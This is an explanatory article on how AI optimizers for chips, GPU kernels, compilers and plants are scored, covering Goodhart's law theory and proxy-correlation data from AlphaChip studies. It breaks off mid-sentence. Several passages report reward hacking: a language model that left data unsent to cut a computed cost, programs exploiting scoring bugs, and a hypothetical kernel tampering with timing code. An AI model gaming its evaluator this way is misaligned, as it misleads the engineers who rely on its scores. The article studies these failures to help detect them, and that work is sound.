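# Proxy Objectives and Evaluator Exploits in AI Engineering Optimization

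## How an engineering optimizer is scored, and two ways the score can mislead

Engineering optimization is the search for a design that does best on some measurable quantity, such as the running time of a program, the power a chip draws or the electricity a cooling plant consumes. Engineers call that quantity the figure of merit. They have long used software for parts of the search, and much of that software now contains trained AI models. The software needs a number to improve, but the figure of merit often takes too long or too much computing power to calculate. Engineers therefore choose a proxy objective, a quantity that is easier to compute, for the software to improve instead. They also need an evaluator, which is the program, simulator or test procedure that computes each candidate design's score.

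A good score can mislead engineers in two ways. The evaluator may measure the proxy correctly, but the proxy may predict the figure of merit poorly. Or the evaluator may contain a fault that gives a useless candidate a high score. Both problems bear on a common argument in AI safety debates that narrow systems, which optimize a single technical quantity, are safer than general-purpose agents. That argument is weaker if engineers cannot tell from that quantity whether the system did what they wanted.

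### The optimization loop

Every system in this field runs a version of the same loop. A search procedure proposes a candidate, an evaluator scores it, and the procedure uses the score to choose the next candidate. The loop repeats until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe the optimizer they used at Berkeley to improve algorithms for networks, databases and cloud computing. One component writes a prompt that states the problem, and a language model responds with a candidate program. The evaluator runs that program on a fixed set of workloads, a database stores the result, and a selector picks stored programs to seed the next prompt. Only the evaluator provides information about how well a candidate works, so its mistakes go uncorrected unless a person reads the candidates. A flawed evaluator steers the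 whole search toward programs that exploit the flaw. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating evaluators automatically, singles out this danger.

Search procedures differ in how they turn scores into new proposals. In reinforcement learning, a model called the agent takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2020) applied this to the step of chip design that decides where each part of a circuit sits on the silicon. The agent places large blocks on a grid one at a time and receives zero reward at every step but the last. After the last block, a simple method places the small logic cells, and the agent's reward is the negative of a weighted sum of estimated wire length and estimated congestion.

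Evolutionary search repeatedly alters the better candidates in a population, scores the results and keeps the best of them for the next round. Older versions make random alterations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) instead uses a large language model, which reads several earlier programs with their scores and writes an edit. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts the model may change, and writes a function that returns the numbers to maximize. Google DeepMind applied the system to data-center scheduling, arithmetic circuits and the code that trains its own language models. Google has since announced that the system is generally available to cloud customers (Tamulevičius).

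A trained model can also score candidate designs. Engineers run a computationally intensive simulator on a modest number of designs, then train a surrogate model to predict its output for new ones. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), this often reduces the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. Here, "learned optimizer" means any search procedure that uses a trained model, whether to propose candidates or to predict their scores.

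### Why the score is rarely the figure of merit

Chip design is the clearest example of scoring that takes too long. A finished chip is judged on its power, performance and area (PPA). Mirhoseini and colleagues report that commercial design tools need many hours, sometimes more than a day, to compute PPA for one layout, while reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 layouts would occupy a single machine for 114 years. The team wanted a reward it could compute in a few milliseconds, so it used estimates. Running only part of the design flow saves time but is still far too slow for such a search. In *PPAPlace* (2026), the full flow took 3.7 hours per layout on average across ten circuits, and stopping after a rough routing of the wires took 12 minutes.

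An optimizer for an industrial plant is hard to score because there is only one plant to test it on. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no faithful simulator of the chiller plants they controlled. The sensors recorded a reading every five minutes, or about 300 a day, so collecting a million readings from one plant would take more than nine years. The readings are also hard to compare because weather, occupancy and sensor calibration change from week to week. The researchers ran their controller and the existing one on alternate days and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

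Running time is a noisy score. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that the same program takes different times on two runs because of small delays in starting the work and in sharing the processor. This noise is especially harmful in a loop that keeps the best score, because among a thousand equally fast candidates, the one with the best measured time is simply the luckiest. Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several evaluations, which helps but requires several times as many runs. Compiler researchers often avoid the problem by scoring something that does not vary between runs. *CompilerDream* (2024), for instance, counts the instructions in the compiler's internal version of the program.

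### GPU kernels, tolerances and speedups

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one computation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers usually write a model in a library such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made kernels one after another. A better kernel makes the same model run faster on the same hardware.

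*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 250 tasks in writing such kernels. Each task contains a short PyTorch program, the reference implementation, which defines the correct output. A language model has to write a replacement that produces the same output faster. The evaluator compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs, then times each program over 100 runs. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the replacement's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the replacement takes 1, the speedup is 2. A value below 1 is a slowdown.

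"The same output" needs a definition. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so nearly every addition rounds, and a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order arrives at a slightly different total. A test that demanded identical digits would reject most correct kernels. Evaluators instead apply a numerical tolerance, and accept an output *o* if it lies close enough to the reference value *r*:

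|*o* − *r*| ≤ atol + rtol × |*r*|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* function sets them by default to 0.00000001 and 0.00001. Kernel tests usually use much looser tolerances. With both set to 0.01 and a reference value of 2, any output from 1.97 to 2.03 passes. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 as too generous for production use and tightens it to 0.0001.

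No single tolerance setting is safe. With both tolerances at 0.01, a kernel that computes nothing and returns zeros passes whenever the correct outputs are all smaller than 0.01. A strict tolerance can also fail an accurate kernel. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a kernel whose output of 0.00146484 agreed with a high-precision calculation to within 0.01%. PyTorch's low-precision reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the standard test flagged the kernel for an error in the reference.

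### A proxy gap, an evaluator exploit and a wrong baseline

Suppose a kernel accounts for 10% of a model's running time, and an optimizer makes it twice as fast. The whole model still takes 95% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.05. The proxy gap is the difference between the improvement in the proxy (the kernel's speed) and the improvement in the figure of merit (the model's speed). It exists here even though every measurement is correct. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) studies this share of running time, arguing that earlier studies measured kernel quality but left the share out. A proxy can also improve while the figure of merit gets worse. For example, a chip layout with shorter estimated wires may be slower once the design is complete.

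An evaluator exploit is a candidate that gets a falsely high score because of a fault in the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues asked a language model to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. When the model was allowed to rewrite the whole file instead of only the routing function, it produced a program that left some of the data unsent. The computed cost fell by 90%, but only because the evaluator did not check that all the data arrived. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions smaller exploits that AlphaEvolve users have met, in which programs return a value of an unexpected type and the scoring function treats it as a high score. These exploits can arise without any intention to cheat, because the optimization loop keeps whatever scores well.

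The third failure comes from the choice of baseline, which lies outside the optimizer. A speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline inflates it. Ouyang and colleagues timed the same generated kernels against PyTorch's ordinary "Eager" mode and against torch.compile, which first merges and rearranges operations. On the 100 tasks that consist of a single operation, the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote a correct kernel that beat Eager in 12% of cases and torch.compile in 38%. torch.compile adds overhead that slows small kernels substantially, which makes it the easier baseline to beat for them. Reporting only the 38% would overstate the achievement, even though the timings are accurate and the kernels correct, because PyTorch users get Eager's speed by default.

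The main reason to distinguish these three problems is that their remedies differ. An exploit stops scoring well once engineers repair the evaluator. A proxy gap remains even with a perfect evaluator, and engineers can shrink it only by choosing a better proxy or measuring the figure of merit directly. A wrong baseline requires a new comparison but no change to the search. Machine-learning researchers often use the term "reward hacking" for any case in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task. The term covers evaluator exploits and some uses of a proxy gap. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists optimizing a poorly correlated proxy and exploiting bugs as separate categories of reward hacking.

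The distinction between an evaluator exploit and a proxy gap is somewhat less clear with surrogate models. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), on the design of power-electronics modules, describes optimizers that drift to the edges of the design space, where the surrogate underestimates mechanical stress. If engineers read the score as the stress that the simulator would compute, the score is false and the design is an evaluator exploit, but if they treat it as a rough guide, the same error looks like a proxy gap. In either case, the usual safeguard is a held-out test that the optimizer did not see and could not fit. For a surrogate, that can simply mean running the full simulator on the winning design.

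### Five settings

Each of the settings below uses the same loop, but how closely the score matches the figure of merit varies considerably. The match is closest in plant control, because the meter measures real energy use. The hard part there is specifying everything else the operators want, such as comfortable rooms and equipment that lasts.

| Setting | Proxy objective | Evaluator | Figure of merit |
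|---|---|---|---|
| Chip placement | Estimated wire length and congestion | A fast program that works from the positions of the blocks | Power, performance and area of the finished chip |
| Compilers | Number of instructions after optimization | The compiler and an instruction counter | Running time or size of the program in use |
| GPU kernels | Speedup over a PyTorch reference on test inputs | A test program that compares outputs and measures time | Running time of the whole model in use |
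| Simulated designs | Predicted stress, drag or similar quantity | A physics simulator or a surrogate model | Behavior of the object once someone builds it |
| Plant control | Metered energy over a short period, within set limits | Meters, sensors and a model trained on their records | Long-run energy use with comfort and equipment intact |

Researchers have studied these failures by several methods, which support conclusions of different strength. A theorem can establish that, under stated assumptions, harder search on an imperfect score widens the gap between that score and the figure of merit, but it does not give the size of the gap for a real chip. In correlation studies, researchers measure both the proxy and the figure of merit on a set of designs. A weak correlation is evidence against the proxy, but a strong one may not hold for designs that a search has pushed to extremes. Interventions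 are more direct because researchers give the optimizer a different target and compare the finished results. Case reports, such as those on the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system for writing GPU kernels, prove that an exploit can happen but reveal little about how often. In audits, researchers re-measure a batch of published results and can estimate how common the problem is, at least in that batch. In controlled experiments, they vary the amount of search or the quality of the evaluator and hold the rest fixed. Observation of deployed controllers comes closest to practice, but the sites are few, and changes in weather and equipment make the results harder to compare.

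## Theory: why searching harder on an imperfect score widens the gap

The usual name for the problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Most writers quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version is precise enough to apply to a chip or a compiler, but researchers have since turned parts of the law into theorems. The most important question for an engineer is whether a longer search makes the chosen design worse or only makes its score too optimistic, and the answer depends on which assumptions a theorem makes.

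### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the best recorded kernel time reflects both real speed and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

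Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Surrogate models have the same weakness. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, the surrogate's errors vary most for wings unlike those in its training data, and optimization pushes toward such wings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, respectively, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

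In causal Goodhart, the engineer's own action breaks the link between the score and the goal. A developer may use an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills, but building many windmills in one area changes the wind, so the model stops being accurate.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a goal of its own. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent raises the measure by changing a variable that the designers had treated as fixed. For example, a language model rewarded for kernel speed could write a kernel that interferes with the test's timing code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned score, does not cover adversarial Goodhart because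 its models were too weak to manipulate the score. It warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased score overstates, on average, the value of the design that scores highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, and with ten alternatives it does so by 1.54.

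*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose A is the alternative with the highest estimate and B is the one that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. B's excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the identity of B does not depend on them. On average, then, A's estimate is at least as high as its true value. The proof assumes only that each estimate is unbiased given the true values, so the errors need not be normal or independent.

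The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper reported 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Shared errors also do less damage than independent ones. A simulator that overstates the lift of every wing by the same amount still ranks the wings correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses such a constant offset to show that a score can be numerically wrong and still safe to optimize.

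Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation, so that a surprisingly good estimate counts for less, and then chooses the option with the best combined estimate. Ben-Haim points out that this requires probability distributions that the analyst may not have.

Splitting the data is not enough either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the predictive model is accurate, the historical data come from random assignment and the analyst tests on a separate sample, yet none of the predicted gain is real. The model is badly wrong only where data are sparse, and the optimizer chooses a point there. Testing on a held-out sample of ordinary designs can therefore miss the error, so the engineer has to test the winning design itself.

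### A worked example with normal errors

Suppose that the proxy score *P* and the true value *V* of a random candidate both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is *r*. Then

*V* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

where *Z* is random, averages zero and does not depend on *P*. An optimizer draws *n* independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Selection acts on *P* and leaves *Z* alone, so the winner's expected true value is *rm*, and its score overstates that value by (1 − *r*)*m*.

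| Correlation *r* | Candidates *n* | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 2.92 |

More search still helps in this example. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.02 to the true value at *r* = 0.6 and 0.17 at *r* = 0.1. But the score rises by 1.70 in both cases, so the engineer cannot tell from it which case applies. The next section covers the correlations that researchers have measured for chips.

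An engineer who knows *r* can multiply the winning score by it to get an unbiased forecast of the design's true value. This correction shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the ranking and the chosen design stay the same. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) calls the overstatement "false optimism" and the true value lost by not choosing the best candidate in the pool "regret". At *r* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, the best candidate has an expected true value of 3.24, so the expected regret is 2.92, the same as the expected false optimism. An engineer can't observe the regret without evaluating the true value of every candidate in the pool.

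The true value can keep rising even if the error depends on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, assume that the proxy is the goal plus an error, that goal and error are jointly normal, and that the goal has the larger variance. As the selection threshold rises, the expected goal grows in proportion to it, with the coefficient

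(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. Among the candidates above the threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal nevertheless falls toward zero. The proxy still separates good candidates from bad ones but says less and less about which of the best is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

### Heavy-tailed errors

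The result is different when very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. So if the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score most likely belongs to an ordinary design with a huge error.

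*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes an optimizer that accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, where the score is the true value plus an independent error. The paper proves two results about what happens as the threshold rises. If the true value has a finite mean and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of an accepted candidate approaches that of a random one, so the benefit of the search disappears. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit.

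As a rough calculation, suppose that the score equals the true value exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator and scores 100 whatever its quality. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, the top-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected true value of 1.52, and the top-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 candidates the expected value drops to 1.19, because there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault and is selected. With 10,000 it is practically zero. This score has a maximum, so its errors are not strictly heavy-tailed, but they affect the search in the same way as heavy-tailed errors.

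*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how selective an engineer can safely be when the proxy's errors are independent of the goal. With heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The paper's formula for normal errors allows much narrower selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy remains informative until the engineer selects roughly the best one in 50 billion.

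Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns reinforcement learning for language models. Developers usually penalize the trained model for departing from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between their outputs. The penalty is supposed to keep the model where the score is reliable. But if the score has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the original model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. Such a policy produces outputs scoring above some huge value *t* with a probability of about *c*/*t*, for a constant *c*, and otherwise behaves like the original model. The average score rises by about *c*, while the penalty shrinks toward zero as *t* grows. If the true value is light-tailed, its average barely rises. This result does not assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

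Choosing the best of *n* samples is safer in this respect because it makes any given output at most *n* times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-*n* avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

### Errors that depend on the quality of the design

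Light tails are not enough to make a long search safe. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are standard normal. The error is zero except for mediocre candidates, those with true values between −1 and 1, whose error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, and no tail is heavy. Yet the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, because a mediocre candidate with a lucky error reaches a very high score more often than an excellent candidate does. A surrogate model that was accurate for excellent wings and noisy for mediocre ones would fail in this way.

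Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the true value is lower. As the proxy rises, the true value falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes it fall faster in this construction, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much harm a search will do.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies candidates that are either right or wrong, as a kernel's output is. It assumes normally distributed scores within each group. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, a longer search first helps and then hurts. The turning point is at roughly

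*n*\* = exp[(*μ*c − *μ*w)² / (2(*σ*w − *σ*c)²)]

where *μ*c and *μ*w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and *σ*c and *σ*w are their standard deviations. Suppose that correct answers score 2 points higher on average with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point comes at about 3,000 candidates, and if it is 2, at about 7. A modest change in the spread of the wrong answers decides whether the engineer should stop almost at once or keep going for thousands of trials.

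Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence may explain why true quality rose and then declined in the language-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because the two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, theorists have also identified conditions under which true quality improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then improves.

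### Proxies that can never mislead

An engineer might avoid this problem by choosing a proxy that never improves when the true objective gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an increase in expected proxy reward can never reduce expected true reward.

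"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random, because cleaning the attic with probability one half then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but is worth less to the owner (0.5 against 1).

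Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are in general hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. They assume a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. They also assume that the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its action probabilities a little in every direction. Under these conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if at least one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and if two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help,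 because those also contain an open set.

For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects that theorem's conditions and proves a similar impossibility result for learned models of an environment, without the exception for finite lists. The exception is of little practical help to an engineer because the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which was impractical to compute.

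Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. Under a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts, a correlated proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse than a reference policy. This is closer to the engineer's usual question of whether the new design beats the existing one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also notes that errors can slow optimization even when they leave the ranking of policies intact.

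### Stopping the search early

Even if hackable proxies are almost unavoidable, engineers can limit how hard they optimize. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often such a limit would matter. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, paired random true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure comes from randomly generated toy problems, so it does not estimate how often the same thing happens in engineering.

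The explanation again uses the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. The achievable combinations form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps in the proxy's direction also raise the true reward. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In engineering terms, a search begins with changes that improve both the proxy and the true objective, and later runs out of them.

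The remedy is a stopping rule. If the engineer knows that the angle between the two directions is at most *θ*, the optimizer stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance traveled falls below sin *θ* times its highest possible rate. If *θ* is 30 degrees, that means stopping once progress slows to half the maximum rate. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to work for every true reward compatible with the angle. The theory assumes a finite environment and a correct bound on the angle, and the protection is lost if the real angle is larger.

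*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also supports limiting optimization. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy specified with limited information does worse than an uninformed policy. With any amount of information, however, some proxy yields a gain if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

### The quantities that only measurement can supply

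To calculate the size of a real proxy gap from any of these theorems, an engineer must first know the correlation, the shape of the error's tail, how the error varies with quality, or the angle between two reward functions, depending on the theorem. Estimating any of these requires measurements of the figure of merit or other information about the errors. For example, *Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a method for finding the number of samples at which best-of-*n* selection begins to hurt, but the method needs a set of candidates whose true outcomes are already known.

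Correlations are the easiest of these quantities to estimate, since a few dozen ordinary designs give a rough figure. Tails are much harder, because finding even one example of a one-in-1,000 fault takes, on average, about 1,000 full checks on random candidates. At the 3.7 hours per layout that *PPAPlace* reported for the complete chip flow, those checks would take a single machine 154 days. Checking only the highest-scoring candidates finds such faults much sooner, because selection concentrates them there, but it shows little about how the score behaves on ordinary designs.

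## Whether wirelength and congestion scores predict the finished chip

Much of the measured evidence on proxy gaps in chip design comes from macro placement. A macro is a large ready-made block, most often a memory, and a modern circuit may contain a few hundred of them. The rest of the circuit is standard cells, which are tiny logic gates and storage elements. Ariane, an open-source processor core used in many placement studies, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells. The macro placer fixes the positions of the macros, and later steps have to work around them.

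After macro placement, software places the standard cells in the remaining space. Clock tree synthesis then builds the network that carries the clock signal to every storage element at nearly the same moment. Global routing assigns each wire to a rough corridor, and detailed routing chooses its exact track. Finally, the tool fixes what problems it can by enlarging gates and inserting buffers, which are amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires. Power and timing are known with reasonable accuracy only after all these steps, so a proxy for macro placement has to predict their outcome from the first step alone.

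### Wirelength, congestion and slack

A net is a set of pins that the wires must connect. Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) draws the smallest rectangle around each net's pins and adds its width to its height:

HPWL = Σ over nets [(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)]

For a net with pins at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), the smallest rectangle enclosing the pins is 4 wide and 3 high, so the net adds 4 + 3 = 7 to the wirelength estimate. If wires run only horizontally and vertically, this sum is the shortest possible wirelength for a net with two or three pins. For larger nets it can be too low, and it never includes detours.

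Papers use "half-perimeter wirelength" (HPWL) for two quantities. Macro HPWL covers only the connections among macros, so a placer can compute it before placing the standard cells. Global HPWL covers macros and standard cells together. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of search methods for placement, describes global HPWL as more closely related to the chip's final performance but much slower to obtain, because the standard cells must be placed first.

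Density is the share of a region's area that components occupy. Congestion is the demand for wiring tracks in a region compared with the supply. Too much congestion forces wires to take detours or prevents the router from finishing.

Timing metrics are based on slack, a signal's deadline minus its arrival time. If three paths on a chip have slacks of +50, −20 and −100 picoseconds, the worst negative slack (WNS) is −100 picoseconds and the total negative slack (TNS), the sum of the negative slacks, is −120 picoseconds. A design that meets all its deadlines has a TNS of zero.

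Shorter wires should help with timing because a long wire has more resistance and capacitance, which delay its signal. But HPWL weights every net equally, while WNS depends only on the slowest path. A placer that shortens a thousand wires with time to spare and lengthens one on the slowest path improves HPWL but makes the chip slower. The buffers and larger gates that the tool adds at the end further weaken the relationship between HPWL and WNS.

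### AlphaChip's proxy cost

AlphaChip is Google's current name for the reinforcement-learning placer that Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced in 2020. Google released the code that calculates its proxy cost only as a compiled program, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out the calculation by reverse engineering. The cost is

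*R* = wirelength + *γ* × density + *λ* × congestion

and lower is better. The wirelength term is the average HPWL per net, divided by the width plus the height of the layout area. To compute density and congestion, the program divides the area into a grid. The density term averages the fullest 10% of grid cells, and the congestion term averages the most crowded 5% of the horizontal and vertical congestion values. Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* gives both weights as 0.01, and the released code sets *γ* to 1 and *λ* to 0.5. The San Diego researchers used 0.5 for both, on the advice of Google engineers.

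The score is quick to compute because the program skips nearly all the slow steps in the full flow. It merges the standard cells into clusters (799 for Google's own version of Ariane, which has 83,000 cells) and positions the clusters by simulating attraction between connected parts and repulsion between overlapping ones. It estimates congestion with simple fixed wiring patterns, such as an L shape between two grid cells. It does not build a clock tree, route wires or compute slack, so timing can affect the reward only indirectly, through the length and crowding of the wires.

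### Rank correlations on one processor core

The San Diego team twice compared this proxy with the results of a complete commercial design flow. In 2023 they used 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in a 45-nanometer technology, all with a proxy cost below 0.9. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* reports the second comparison, which used 30 layouts of Ariane in an academic 7-nanometer technology, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. The paper is the third version of a preprint that first appeared in 2023, and a journal accepted this version in December 2025.

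Both papers report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A coefficient of 0.4 means the proxy ranks the better of two layouts higher 70% of the time, and a coefficient of zero means it does no better than chance.

| Final metric | Correlation, 15 layouts at 45 nm | Correlation, 30 layouts at 7 nm | Pairs ranked correctly at 7 nm |
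|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| WNS | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| TNS | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |

If the quantities were normally distributed, the coefficient of 0.402 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.59, and 0.090 to about 0.14. These values are close to the two cases in the theoretical example of choosing the best of *n* candidates, so a search on this proxy would improve routed wirelength a fair amount and timing very little. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues conclude that relying on the proxy as a target "is not a sound physical design strategy".

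The samples are small for such a firm conclusion. When two quantities are unrelated, a Kendall coefficient from 30 layouts has a standard error of about 0.13, and one from 15 layouts about 0.19. The 7-nanometer results for routed wirelength and power are therefore probably real. The timing results are consistent with no relationship, but also with a true coefficient of around 0.3. None of the 45-nanometer results is distinguishable from zero, so the apparent changes between the two columns may be due to chance.

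Proxy cost was more closely correlated with timing in other data from the later paper. To study random variation, the team trained AlphaChip nine times on the 7-nanometer Ariane and listed the proxy cost and final metrics of each result. The layout with the lowest proxy cost, 0.934, also had the best TNS, at −59.9 nanoseconds, and the two layouts with the next lowest costs were second and fourth best. Kendall's coefficient, calculated from the nine runs, is 0.72. The paper also lists ten runs of simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds. For those runs the coefficient is 0.29. Nine or ten runs cannot overturn a result from 30, but the coefficient for timing ranges from 0.09 to 0.72 on a single design, so it depends heavily on which layouts are in the sample.

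The repeated runs show that timing can vary widely between layouts with almost the same score. The ten annealing layouts had proxy costs between 0.912 and 0.943, a difference of about 3%. Their total negative slack ranged from −37.3 to −141.1 nanoseconds, and the layout with the lowest proxy cost ranked fifth on this measure.

### The best score and the worst timing on the same layout

The gap is easiest to see on BlackParrot, a processor with four cores, 220 macros and several hundred thousand standard cells. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues produced layouts with several methods and ran each one through the same commercial design flow in 45-nanometer technology. Simulated annealing and AlphaChip both minimized the proxy cost. The academic placer RePlAce, a commercial placer from Cadence and human experts worked toward other objectives. One AlphaChip run started from a model that Google had trained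 on 20 blocks of its own chips, and the other started from scratch.

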